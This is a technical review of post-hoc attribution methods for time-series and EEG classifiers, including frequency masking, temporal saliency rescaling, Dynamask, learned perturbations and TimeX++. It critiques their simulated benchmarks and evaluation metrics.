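The masks are also coarse. Each has ten values across the two-sided spectrum, but the two halves mirror each other, so there are only five distinct bands. At 200 samples a second, each band is 20 Hz wide, and the first contains delta, theta and alpha. Wang and colleagues can therefore say little about which of the classical rhythms these networks use.

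### Ringing, lost amplitude and leakage

Setting frequencies to zero also has side effects. One is ringing, in which an abrupt cut in the spectrum creates oscillations that spread through time. Brüsch and colleagues demonstrate it with a recording of a man saying "one". When they keep only the band from 124 to 130 Hz and set all other frequencies to zero, spurious oscillations appear, most clearly in the first 0.35 seconds. A filter with a finite number of weights avoids most of this because its effects can't spread beyond its length. FLEXtime's filters for digits last 63 milliseconds, but its filters for sleep recordings last nine seconds and can still smear a short event such as a spindle.

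Removing a strong band also makes the whole signal weaker. Suppose an EEG consists of a delta wave with amplitude 20 and a theta wave with amplitude 5. Removing delta lowers the standard deviation from 14.6 to 3.5, so a network that only measured the overall size of the signal would appear to depend on delta. A possible check is to rescale the altered signal to its original standard deviation and see whether the score stays the same, although this makes the theta wave's amplitude about four times as large.

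Leakage is a problem when a rhythm doesn't complete a whole number of cycles in the recording. If the sine wave from the beginning of this section had 10.5 cycles instead of 10, its energy would spread over many frequencies of the transform, with about 40% at each of the two nearest, 10 and 11 cycles. Removing one of these would leave most of the wave, and removing both would leave about a fifth of its energy. Single-frequency scores can therefore understate a rhythm's importance, so wider bands are usually safer.

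Short windows make it even harder to separate frequencies. In the artificial signals of Vielhaben and colleagues, all the sine waves had fewer than 60 cycles per recording. A window one tenth as long as the recording can only distinguish frequencies that are about ten cycles per recording apart, which leaves about six distinct values for the whole range. The share of relevance on the informative frequencies was 0.94 for the whole recording, 0.80 with windows half as long, and 0.36 with windows one tenth as long.

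## Simulated signals in which the informative part is known

Artificial data allow a stricter test of an attribution method than agreement with experts' definitions of sleep stages. An investigator generates background noise, inserts a class-defining pattern at a known place, trains a network on these signals, and measures how much of the attribution falls there. The FreqRISE test placed the pattern at known frequencies, and other researchers have placed it at known times and in known channels.

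A planted signal shows only where the information is in the data. The network may need just a fraction of that information, or may solve the task with a cue that the investigator planted by accident. An attribution that correctly identifies what the network used will then get a poor score.

### A box in a grid of 2,500 values

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built 70 artificial data sets. Each series has 50 channels and 50 time steps, forming a grid of 2,500 cells. They filled each grid with one of seven kinds of background, generated independently for each channel. The simplest is Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. In an autoregressive background, each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise. The others are a continuous-time version of this process, a nonlinear version that also depends on the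 last ten values, a noisy sine wave, a wave of varying amplitude and frequency, and a mixture of Gaussian processes.

They then chose a set of cells, usually a rectangular box, and added 1 to each of them in the positive class and subtracted 1 in the negative class. There were ten layouts:

| Layout | Informative cells | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle box | A block at a fixed place | Over 35% of the grid, or under 10% |
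| Moving box | A block whose place differs between series | Over 35% of the grid, or under 10% |
| Rare time | Most channels during a short window | Fixed or moving, under 5% of the grid |
| Rare feature | A few channels for most of the time | Fixed or moving, under 5% of the grid |
| Positional | A block whose position, not its sign, defines the class | Position in time, or position among the channels |

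They also included images of handwritten digits, treating one axis of the image as time.

### Three cells are enough

In the large middle box on Gaussian noise, the average of n informative cells is +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1/√n. A classifier that only checks the sign of this average is therefore right with probability Φ(√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 95.8% for three cells and 99.9% for nine. The box has more than 875 cells, so a network could pass the 95% accuracy that Ismail and colleagues required before reporting its results while using about one informative cell in 300. A faithful attribution for that network would leave nearly all of the box blank.

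Ismail and colleagues recognise that a network may not need every informative cell. On some backgrounds, though, a good network should also use cells outside the box. In the autoregressive process, each value mostly repeats the one before it, so subtracting 0.9 times the previous value removes most of the noise and lowers the variance from 5.3 to 1. At the first time step of the box, this subtraction leaves the full shift of 1, because the previous value has no shift. Inside the box, it leaves only 0.1. The best possible classifier exploits this, and for regularly spaced samples its weights in each informative channel are proportional to:

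| Time step | Weight |
|---|---|
| Just before the box | −0.90 |
| First step of the box | 0.91 |
| Each step in the interior | 0.01 |
| Last step of the box | 0.91 |
| Just after the box | −0.90 |

The cells just outside the box are suppressors, like electrode C4 in the movement example. If the box is 30 steps long, 46% of this ideal classifier's total absolute gradient falls outside it, and the benchmark counts all of that as error. A trained network will not match these weights exactly, but better networks should come closer.

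The generator makes it easy to test whether the network relies on cues outside the box. An investigator can replace the box with background and see whether accuracy drops to chance, or swap the boxes of a positive and a negative series and see whether the predictions swap too. Neither test shows which cells inside the box the network uses, but together they would rule out a solution that ignores the box.

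### Four networks and ten methods

The four networks were a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads the series one step at a time; an LSTM with attention to earlier inputs; a transformer; and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), the only one-dimensional convolutional network of the four.

Six of the attribution methods use gradients: plain gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, SmoothGrad, Gradient SHAP and DeepSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT scores over several references. Three other methods perturb the input. Feature ablation replaces one cell at a time with a baseline value, and feature occlusion replaces a contiguous region. Feature permutation exchanges a cell's values between the series in a batch, so the replacement is always a value that occurred in that cell. The tenth method estimates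 Shapley values from random orderings. As a control, Ismail and colleagues took the scores of a randomly chosen method and shuffled them over the grid.

They checked each map in two ways. In a deletion test, they removed the highest-scored cells until these accounted for 10% of the total score, then 20%, and so on. They filled the removed cells with fresh background, which they could do only because they knew the process that generates it. They argue that this avoids out-of-distribution inputs. It reduces the problem, but a series whose whole box has been replaced with background belongs to neither class, and no such series appeared in the training data.

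They also computed precision and recall, weighting each cell by its score R:

precision = Σ R(selected cells in the box) / Σ R(all selected cells)

recall = Σ R(selected cells in the box) / Σ R(all cells in the box).

Weighted recall can be high even when a method misses most of the informative cells. Suppose a method gives one of ten informative cells a score of 1 and the other nine a score of 0. Ordinary recall after selecting the top cell is 10%, but weighted recall is 100%, because the nine missed cells add nothing to the denominator. An accurate map of a network that uses only three informative cells is rightly not penalised for leaving out the rest, but neither is a map that misses cells the network does use.

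### The right moment, in every channel

No method was consistently best, and the choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method. For the LSTM, deleting the highest-scored cells reduced accuracy hardly more than deleting random ones. For the TCN, accuracy fell most steeply on all data sets when the deleted cells were chosen by plain gradients or SmoothGrad.

Most methods found the informative time steps but not the informative channels. When one channel had a high score at a time step, nearly all the other channels at that step did too, whatever their values. Recall over channels was therefore very high and precision very low.

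To find out why, Ismail and colleagues trained an ordinary two-dimensional convolutional network on the whole grid as an image. Its maps separated the informative cells from the rest, while the TCN's maps showed vertical stripes. The researchers also rearranged the digit images for the TCN. Its maps were readable with all 784 pixels in a single channel, but much less readable with two or 28 channels. Ismail and colleagues conclude that attributions fail when time and channels are mixed, and leave the mathematical mechanism as an open question.

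The way a one-dimensional convolution handles channels probably explains part of it. Its filters slide along time only and combine all channels at once. For filters one sample long, the gradient at channel i and time t is

Σₖ wₖ(i) · bₖ(t),

where wₖ(i) is the weight of filter k for channel i, and bₖ(t) is the gradient of the output with respect to that filter's response at time t. The factor bₖ(t) is the same for every channel. If the output is sensitive to the responses at some moment, every channel with a nonzero weight gets a score there, including channels that contain only noise at that moment. The weights can't change over time either, so a channel that is informative only early in the recording keeps its weight to the end. A two-dimensional filter covers only a few neighbouring rows and gives a separate response at each position, so later layers can ignore some rows.

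On this account, the stripes may correctly describe the TCN. A network that has learned to ignore noise on average can still respond to it slightly in each series. The perturbation methods also produced stripes, which fits this account. Occlusion also has a simpler reason to produce them. Some of the regions that Ismail and colleagues occluded covered several channels of the same time step, and all the cells in a region share one score.

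### Time steps first, then channels

Ismail and colleagues used the reliable half of these maps to repair the other half. Their method, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any attribution method R:

1. Set all channels at time t to zero and recompute the whole map. The time score is the total change, Δₜ = Σ |R(X) − R(X with time t masked)|, summed over all cells.
2. If Δₜ is above a threshold α, set one channel i at that time to zero and compute Δᵢ, the total change in the map, in the same way. If Δₜ is below the threshold, use Δᵢ = 0.
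3. Give the cell the score Δᵢ · Δₜ.

This is occlusion with a different outcome. Instead of the change in the network's output, it measures the change in an attribution map.

The table shows the TCN's results on two layouts. The first two columns for each layout give the areas under the precision–recall curve and the precision curve, where higher is better. The third column gives the area under the accuracy curve in the deletion test, where lower is better.

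| Method | Middle box: precision–recall | Precision | Accuracy | Moving box: precision–recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.331 | 0.328 | 64.9 | 0.225 | 0.229 | 95.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 0.300 | 64.0 | 0.241 | 0.247 | 92.9 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 0.344 | 68.3 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 94.1 |
| TSR with gradient | 0.399 | 0.381 | 62.2 | 0.335 | 0.326 | 84.0 |

Rescaling (TSR) raised the gradient's precision–recall area by a fifth for the middle box and by half for the moving box, but from a low starting point. If more than 35% of the cells are informative, choosing cells at random gives a precision of about 0.35 or more. Plain gradients therefore did no better than chance here, and TSR did only slightly better, unless the areas are scaled so that a perfect map scores below 1.

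The other rows show that the two kinds of check can disagree. SmoothGrad caused a larger drop in accuracy than DeepSHAP in the deletion test on both layouts, yet less of its score fell on the box. Ismail and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, as the steepest drops in accuracy mostly came from methods with the lowest precision and recall. They take this as a reason not to trust deletion tests alone. It could equally be a reason not to trust the box, since it only marks where the generator put the informative signal, while the deletion test measures what the network uses.

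TSR can also give misleading scores. In a purely linear network, masking a cell never changes the gradient, so TSR with plain gradients gives every cell a score of 0. In the step detector, with its signal (2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 6, 2), the gradient changes only if masking moves the largest step. Setting sample 7 to zero moves it by removing the higher bump, and setting sample 3 to zero moves it by turning the first step into a step of 5. Both samples get a time score of 4 and all others get 0, although sample 3 is flat background. For SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP, rescaling didn't clearly improve the maps, perhaps because both add random noise, so the map changes a little even when masking has no effect.

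The method also takes a lot of computation. For a grid of 50 by 50, it needs up to 2,550 maps, or 300 if only a tenth of the time steps pass the threshold. A simpler version needs only 100 maps. It masks each time step and each whole channel once and multiplies the two scores, so it can't represent evidence that moves between channels. If channel A matters early and channel B matters late, both channels and both moments get high scores, so all four combinations do too.

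### Where, when and at which frequency

In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) simulated EEG signals, which resemble real brain signals more closely than constant boxes in noise do, and varied one property at a time. In the temporal task, four classes differed in an event-related potential, a brief voltage response. In the spectral task, four classes differed in frequency, and in the spatial task, two classes differed in their distribution over the scalp.

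The simulations also varied the noise level. At the lowest noise level, a signal-to-noise ratio of −3.5 decibels, the planted signal had a little under half the power of the noise, and the networks were at least 98% accurate on every task. At −23 decibels, the noise had 200 times the power of the signal. Accuracy was then 74% on the temporal task and 42% on the spectral task, where guessing gives 25%, and 72% on the spatial task, where guessing gives 50%.

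They compared twelve attribution methods, including gradients, gradient times input, LRP, DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM and several variants of class activation maps. They also tested guided backpropagation and deconvolution, which alter how the backward pass treats ReLUs. For moments and frequencies, they measured the share of the attribution that fell on the planted signal. For electrodes, they instead measured the similarity between the map and the true scalp distribution, because the skull and scalp conduct every source to every electrode to some degree.

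Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal also applied two randomisation checks. In the weight randomisation test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones and recomputed the maps. In the other, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. The maps should change in both cases, and they measured how similar the new maps were to the originals.

| Method | When | At which frequency | Where | Did the maps change with randomisation? |
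|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Best | Best | Fairly good | Yes |
| LRP, gradient times input | Close behind | Close behind | Fairly good | Yes |
| Plain gradient saliency | Good | Good | Good | Too little |
| Guided backpropagation | Good | Good | Among the worst | Too little |
| Grad-CAM | Poor | Poor | Among the best | Mostly |
| Grad-CAM++ | Worst | Among the worst | Good | Too little |

Plain saliency maps stayed similar when the labels or the weights were random, so a good-looking map was no evidence that the network had learned anything. The method would still have looked like a safe choice if the study had checked only where the saliency scores fell. Among 5,951 publications on neural networks and EEG, the study found only 33 that used some form of model explanation, and more of these used saliency than any other method.

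The result conflicts with earlier work on images, which Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal cite, where only plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed such checks. A method that passes on one kind of data evidently must be rechecked on another.

The random-label check is the less conclusive of the two. A network that memorises randomly labelled trials may still respond to the event-related potential, because that is the most regular feature in the trials, and a faithful map would then hardly change. This can't fully explain why the saliency maps hardly changed, though, because DeepLIFT's maps did change.

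Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal recommend DeepLIFT, which had the best overall balance. LRP and gradient times input were close behind on both tasks that DeepLIFT won, but this adds little support because the three methods are so closely related. Grad-CAM was better at locating a signal on the scalp, although its performance fell faster than that of other methods at the highest noise levels.

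None of the twelve was an occlusion method, so the study can't show whether DeepLIFT is better than occlusion for EEG. Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal restricted their comparison to backpropagation methods, the largest group in the literature. They also object to occlusion when the output depends on several separate parts of the signal, because the investigator would have to know the width and shape of the mask in advance. The objection is sound for real EEG, as the step detector shows. In a simulation, however, the investigator knows the width of the planted signal, so they could have measured how much a badly chosen mask matters.

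### Classes without a place in time

Unlike a box or a brief potential, the frequency of a continuous wave has no location in the signal. In *What about the Latent Space?*, Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) examined what attributions show in such cases. They call a property like frequency latent because it belongs to the process that generates the signal rather than to any one part of it.

Ten experiments used simulated single-channel signals made by adding sine waves. In four, the class depended on whether the signal contained a characteristic shape, a fifth as long as the recording, at the start, middle or end or at a random place. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant wave, in signals made of either one or ten waves. The experiments compared five attribution methods. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT use gradients, while LIME and Kernel SHAP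 are perturbation methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for randomly altered copies of the input, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values in a similar way. The fifth method, input-cell attention, is part of one of the LSTMs tested and doesn't apply to convolutional networks.

When the class depended on a latent property, neither the gradient methods nor the perturbation methods gave interpretable attributions. An ordinary LSTM was itself close to chance on phase, with 51.6% accuracy, but the convolutional networks recognised all three latent properties reliably:

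| Network | Short shape | Frequency | Phase | Amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 62.2% | 96.1% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| TCN | 74.4% | 96.1% | 98.4% | 99.8% |

The convolutional network was least accurate on the task for which scores over time are suitable. If a network has only 62% accuracy, an attribution that misses the planted shape may well be right, because the network can't be using that shape reliably. Ismail and colleagues avoided this particular problem by requiring high accuracy before scoring the maps.

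Accurate scores over time can still mislead. Suppose the dominant wave has an amplitude of 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The classes then differ by 2 at the peaks and by nothing where the wave crosses zero, so a faithful map has a stripe at every peak and trough. A network that recognises the frequency or the phase could produce similar stripes. A reader would see that the peaks matter and might conclude that the network detects individual events.

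An earlier version of the study, *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, claims that no existing method for trained networks can highlight latent information. This claim is too strong, because Schirrmeister and colleagues had already perturbed the amplitude of each frequency to explain their movement networks. But the phase experiments do show a limit of frequency maps. If two classes contain the same wave at different phases, removing that frequency destroys the evidence, so the map correctly marks the frequency as important but doesn't show that the network uses its phase rather than its amplitude.

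*What about the Latent Space?* recommends applying methods of several kinds and checking where the scores are high. If high scores are concentrated in one segment, the network probably uses a local shape. If the maps make no sense, the next step is to find a similar recording from the other class and compare the two. In the simulations, these comparisons revealed differences in amplitude and phase. An investigator who already suspects a latent property can compute it explicitly and train on the result, which allows ordinary attribution methods to score it.

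### A weak cue left unmarked

More recent benchmarks deliberately add competing patterns. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, planted short patterns in series with four channels, 128 time steps and three classes. The background is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.18. Each pattern lasts 16 steps and has a simple shape, such as a square wave or a bump. They used four data sets, in which only the class-defining patterns count as correct:

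- Localized-Context has one class-defining pattern. The whole last channel also has a weak offset that depends on the class.
- Composition-Context has two class-defining patterns, one in each half, and the same offset.
- Distractor has two class-defining patterns and one strong pattern unrelated to the class.
- Multi-Distractor has three such unrelated patterns.

The AnchorMoE paper tested its own network, whose class score is a sum of contributions from short segments. These contributions serve as the network's attribution. The comparison included gradient methods, a learned mask (DynaMask) and a method that fills gaps with generated values (FIT). The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve for correctly classified series.

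| Attribution | Localized-Context | Composition-Context | Distractor | Multi-Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.199 | 0.389 | 0.392 | 0.396 |
| Gradient | 0.148 | 0.317 | 0.512 | 0.492 |
| Gradient times input | 0.165 | 0.348 | 0.573 | 0.552 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.458 | 0.734 | 0.657 |
| DynaMask | 0.207 | 0.411 | 0.469 | 0.489 |
| FIT | 0.353 | 0.510 | 0.578 | 0.589 |
| AnchorMoE | 0.584 | 0.643 | 0.799 | 0.746 |

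(DeepLIFT had exactly the same scores as gradient times input on all four data sets.)

Xie and colleagues attribute the low scores of gradient methods on the first two data sets to a weakness of those methods. Another possible explanation is the offset, which reveals the class. Suppose it differs by 0.05 between two classes, less than a third of the noise in a single sample. Averaging over 128 samples reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.016, so the average of the last channel alone tells the two classes apart 94% of the time. Convolutional networks with global average pooling are well suited to finding this kind of cue, which is weak in each sample but can be strong over the whole recording.

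Composition-Context and Distractor are the best pair to compare because both have two class-defining patterns and nearly the same random score. Integrated gradients scored 0.458 on Composition-Context, which has a weak offset, and 0.734 on Distractor, which has a strong distractor. The distractor is easier to see, but only the offset helps to predict the class. One would expect these scores if the network used the offset and the attributions reflected that.

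AnchorMoE's scores don't establish whether the network uses the planted pattern or the offset, because the network compares each segment with the average of all segments before computing its contribution. Information about the offset can therefore enter the score of a segment that contains a planted pattern. Xie and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a poorly trained network would show its reliance on background noise. Testing the network on series that combine the offset of one class with the pattern of another would show which it uses, and therefore whether the mask of correct answers is the right standard for that network.

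## Masks found by optimisation, and what to put in the gaps

A small sliding window misses redundant evidence, and finding it with random masks takes thousands of runs. A third option is to treat the mask as a set of adjustable numbers and optimise them by gradient descent. FLEXtime does this for frequency bands, and other methods do it for time steps and channels.

The search can look for a preservation mask, which keeps as little of the signal as possible without changing the output, or a deletion mask, which replaces as little as possible while changing the output as much as possible. The two masks differ for the step detector, whose output is 4 on the signal (2, 2, 2, 5, 2, 2, 6, 2). If the replacement is the background value of 2, the preservation mask keeps only sample 7, because the second bump alone gives a step of 4. A deletion mask with room for two samples replaces both bumps and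 lowers the output to 0. A preservation mask therefore shows what is enough to produce the output, but it can miss redundant evidence that a deletion mask can find.

### Dynamask

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, brought this kind of search from images to time series. Their method, Dynamask, gives every channel i at every time step t its own mask value m, with 1 for samples to keep. It computes the replacements from neighbouring samples of the same channel, in one of three ways:

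- a moving average, where the altered sample is m · x + (1 − m) · μ and μ is the mean of the samples from t − W to t + W
- a past average, which is the same except that μ only uses the samples from t − W to t
- a Gaussian blur, a weighted average of the surrounding samples that becomes wider as m falls, with a standard deviation of σ = σₘₐₓ · (1 − m)

The search minimises a loss with three terms:

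L = L_match + λₐ · L_size + λ_c · L_smooth.

For a classifier, L_match is the cross-entropy −Σ f(X) · log f(altered X), which is smallest when the network gives the same probabilities for the altered X as for X. L_smooth adds up |m(t+1, i) − m(t, i)| over all time steps and channels, so it penalises masks that switch on and off.

L_size compares the mask with a target size a, the fraction of samples to keep. It sorts the mask values and takes their squared distance to a list of zeros followed by ones, where the fraction of ones is a. With ten samples and a = 0.2, a mask with two ones and eight zeros has a penalty of 0. A mask with four values of 0.5 and six zeros has the same total, but its penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1. The term pushes the values towards 0 or 1, which makes the mask easier to read.

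The search then runs as follows:

1. Set every mask value to 0.5.
2. Build the altered series and run the network on it.
3. Compute the loss and its gradient with respect to every mask value.
4. Change the mask to reduce the loss, and clip its values to between 0 and 1.
5. Increase λₐ slightly and repeat, typically 1,000 times.

λₐ starts low, so the early steps mostly find samples that matter to the output, and the later steps force a choice between keeping and replacing them. Crabbé and van der Schaar can also repeat the search for several sizes and choose the smallest mask that reproduces the output closely enough. On series with 200 time steps and three channels, this took about 50 seconds per series.

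A sample with a mask value of 0 can still contribute to its own replacement. In their artificial tests, Crabbé and van der Schaar used the blur with σₘₐₓ = 1, so a fully masked sample contributes 40% of its replacement. The blur's width matters even more for raw recordings. At 100 samples a second, this blur leaves a 2 Hz delta wave with 99% of its amplitude and a 13 Hz spindle with 72%. A network that recognised deep sleep by its delta waves would give nearly the same output with every sample masked, so the mask could mark no samples as important even though the network depended on them.

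### A test that exact scores fail

In their first test, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the network with a known formula. Each series had 50 channels and 50 time steps, and the formula summed the squares of about 5% of the values. They averaged precision and recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Every method had a precision of at least 0.99. When the summed values were in five channels, Dynamask had a recall of 0.58, while occlusion, integrated gradients and sampled Shapley values had 0.14.

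The other methods' lower recall doesn't mean that they missed anything. Recall averaged over all thresholds is the mean score of the informative cells, after rescaling so that the highest score is 1. Each cell's exact contribution is the square of its value. Among the squares of about 130 normally distributed values, the largest is typically around eight times the mean, so exact scores would have a recall of about 0.13. Dynamask scored higher because it pushes its values towards 1, whether a cell contributes a lot or a little.

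### The hidden Markov benchmark

The second test, which Crabbé and van der Schaar adapted from earlier work, uses data from a hidden Markov model, a random process that switches between states the network can't see. The process has two states, and the data have three channels and 200 time steps. At each step, the network has to predict a label whose probability depends on channel 2 in one state and channel 3 in the other. Only the channel the label depends on at that step counts as informative.

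The network was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, not a convolutional network. Enguehard (2023) found problems in the original Dynamask code and then repeated the test with another GRU in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*.

| Method | Precision, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Precision, 2023 | Recall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
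| Enguehard's method | – | – | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Occlusion | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Always channel 3 (calculated) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The precision of integrated gradients rose from 0.56 to 0.92 between the two versions, a larger change than most differences between methods, so rankings from this benchmark depend heavily on the implementation.

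The last row is my calculation from the probabilities that Crabbé and van der Schaar give for moving between the states, not a published result. Whichever state the process is in, there is a 0.9 probability that the next state is the one that uses channel 3. If the data follow these probabilities, each state is independent of the one before, and a map that marks channel 3 at every step is right 90% of the time without using the network or the series. It beats Dynamask on both measures in both versions. On two other measures, the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves, it would score about 0.93 and 0.84, compared with 0.93 and 0.85 for Dynamask in 2021. A method can therefore do well on this benchmark without tracking the hidden state.

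The benchmark treats only one channel as informative at each step, which is also questionable. The network has to infer the state, and channels 2 and 3 both help to identify it, because their means each differ by 2 between the states while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9. A good network would use both channels at every step, so the benchmark would count part of a faithful attribution as an error.

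### Hospital records

Both studies also explained a GRU that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die in hospital. The GRU uses 48 hourly values of measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure, from the public database MIMIC-III. The important cells are unknown here, so the studies used deletion tests.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced each of the highest-scored cells with the patient's own average for that measurement, and Dynamask's choices changed the predictions more than those of the other methods. For this test, they had searched for deletion masks by replacing values with a moving average with W = 48 hours. This window covers the whole stay, so the replacement was essentially the same in the search and the test. Dynamask therefore optimised almost exactly what the test measured, unlike the other methods. Even so, few predictions switched between survival and death.

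### Learning the replacement as well

Enguehard objects that a local average is a poor replacement for a repeating pattern. If a series has a spike at regular intervals, blurring one of them creates an irregularity that the network may respond to, even if it never used that spike. Another spike would be a better replacement, but it is far away in time and the blur can't reach it. He therefore trains a small GRU together with the mask to produce the replacement values r(X), and minimises

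λ₁ · Σ|m| + λ₂ · Σ|r(X)| + L_match.

The first term keeps the mask small. The second is needed because the replacement GRU receives the whole series, including the masked parts. Without this penalty, the GRU could copy the series, which would reproduce the output even with an empty mask.

The penalty discourages copying but doesn't prevent it. For the step detector with both weights set to 1, the way to get its output of 4 with the lowest total penalty is to keep two thirds of sample 7 and replace everything else with zeros, which gives a total of 0.67. If the same signal is expressed in units ten times as large, the second bump has a height of 0.4. The replacement GRU can then produce a step of 0.4 by itself with a penalty of 0.4, so the best mask is empty and no sample gets a score. Standardising the signals, as with the hospital records, makes the weights easier to choose, but a low mask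 value can still mean that the replacement contained the evidence.

The weights also matter in the hidden Markov test. With λ₂ = 1, precision and recall were 0.63 and 0.83 for λ₁ = 0.1, 0.89 and 0.75 for λ₁ = 1, and 0.30 and 0.16 for λ₁ = 10. Enguehard could see that λ₁ = 1 was a good choice because he knew which cells were informative, but nobody knows this for a real recording.

For the hospital records, he replaced the top 20% of cells with either the patient's average or zero. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed the same, where lower is better, and the cross-entropy between the old and new predictions, where higher is better.

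| Method | Same prediction (average) | Cross-entropy (average) | Same prediction (zero) | Cross-entropy (zero) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | 0.990 | 0.097 | 0.975 | 0.106 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.988 | 0.098 | 0.972 | 0.127 |
| New objective, zeros as replacement | 0.981 | 0.116 | 0.951 | 0.305 |
| New objective, learned from the whole series | 0.981 | 0.118 | 0.943 | 0.318 |
| New objective, learned from past values only | 0.980 | 0.122 | 0.943 | 0.344 |

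Enguehard concludes that learned replacements are preferable to fixed ones. But the third row, which has no learned replacement, already achieves at least 90% of the improvement in cross-entropy from Dynamask to his main method, the fourth row. Most of the gain must therefore come from something else, such as the different objective or the use of zeros. Enguehard suggests why zeros might help. The measurements are standardised, so zero is the average over all patients, and many measurements barely change in 48 hours. If a patient's blood pressure is constantly low, replacing it with that patient's own average removes almost no information, whereas replacing it with zero hides that it is low.

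His masks gave the highest scores to the last hours of the stay. To check this, he replaced early measurements, which hardly affected the predictions of death, and the last 12, which turned all of them into predictions of survival. This is good evidence about which hours the GRU uses, but weaker evidence about which hours matter for patients, because recurrent networks tend to forget early inputs, as Crabbé and van der Schaar point out about similar masks.

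### Generating a complete series

TimeX (2023) and TimeX++ (2024) use a network to produce the masks, so they don't need a new search for every recording. TimeX trains a second predictive model along with the masks and keeps it consistent with the network being explained. TimeX++ works with that network directly, and *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends it to counterfactuals, which are altered series that the network assigns to a different class.

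An information bottleneck is a compressed version of the input that contains as little information as possible about the input and as much as possible about the prediction. TimeX++ approximates this in four steps:

1. One network, the extractor, gives every cell a probability of being kept and draws a mask of zeros and ones.
2. Random values from the data set fill the removed cells.
3. Another network, the generator, produces a complete series. Penalties keep it close to the filled series and make the generated series similar to real ones overall.
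4. The original network classifies the generated series, and the extractor and generator learn to preserve its output.

The main argument for the framework is that earlier masks produce out-of-distribution inputs. On three of the four artificial data sets, TimeX++ clearly reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, one measure of the distance between the altered and the real series. On the fourth, the divergence fell only from 0.571, with the mean as replacement, to 0.538. The claim that the method "mathematically eliminates" the problem is therefore too strong.

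An ablation also removed one term of the loss at a time. Removing the term that keeps the generated series similar to the data lowered the area under the precision–recall curve only slightly, from 0.891 to 0.830 on one artificial data set, from 0.759 to 0.748 on another and from 0.660 to 0.642 on ECGs. Removing another term, apparently the one that ties the generated series to the filled one, reduced all three to below 0.2. This may be the copying problem again, because the generator also receives the original series and, if nothing ties it to the mask, can reproduce the evidence whatever the mask removes. These results suggest that preventing copying matters more for this method than avoiding out-of-distribution inputs, though such inputs may still be a serious problem.

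The term that should keep the mask small is also odd, because it doesn't favour small masks for attributions. It compares each cell's probability with a default value r, which is 0.5 here. The penalty is therefore zero when every probability is 0.5, and equally high for keeping everything and removing everything. For counterfactuals, r is 0.1, so the penalty does favour small masks.

The model being explained is a Transformer in most of the tests, but some repeat the comparison with a convolutional network. The table gives areas under the precision–recall curve on two artificial data sets, FreqShapes (one channel) and SeqComb-MV (four channels), and on single-channel ECGs.

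| Method | FreqShapes: convolutional | Transformer | SeqComb-MV: convolutional | Transformer | ECG: convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.991 | 0.752 | 0.598 | 0.330 | 0.495 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.257 | 0.220 | 0.455 | 0.314 | 0.460 | 0.328 |
| TimeX | 0.749 | 0.832 | 0.702 | 0.688 | 0.640 | 0.472 |
| TimeX++ | 0.913 | 0.891 | 0.782 | 0.759 | 0.673 | 0.660 |

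Integrated gradients was nearly perfect for the convolutional network on FreqShapes, where it beat both versions of TimeX, but it was worse than both with the Transformer. TimeX++ was best for the convolutional network on the other two data sets. Results for a Transformer or a GRU are therefore a poor guide to choosing a method for a convolutional network.

Dynamask was always last in this table. For the convolutional network on ECGs, it had an average precision of 0.72 but a recall of only 0.13. One would expect this from a preservation mask if a small part of the heartbeat is enough for the prediction. The ECGs contain no planted signal, so their correct answers can only reflect which parts of the heartbeat ought to matter.

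TimeX++ is clearly faster. After training for 3 to 15 minutes, it explained a set of EEG recordings about 1,800 times as fast as Dynamask and 77 times as fast as integrated gradients. In a deletion test on the same recordings, the result depended heavily on the replacement value. Replacing the 10% of cells that Dynamask ranked highest with the mean lowered the Transformer's performance only to 0.82, but replacing them with zeros lowered it to 0.36. Replacing random cells left it at 0.94 with either value.

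Penalties for size and roughness make masks look tidy but do not guarantee that they are faithful. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to a signal can alter the prediction while the explanation still looks normal.

### Neighbouring electrodes as the replacement

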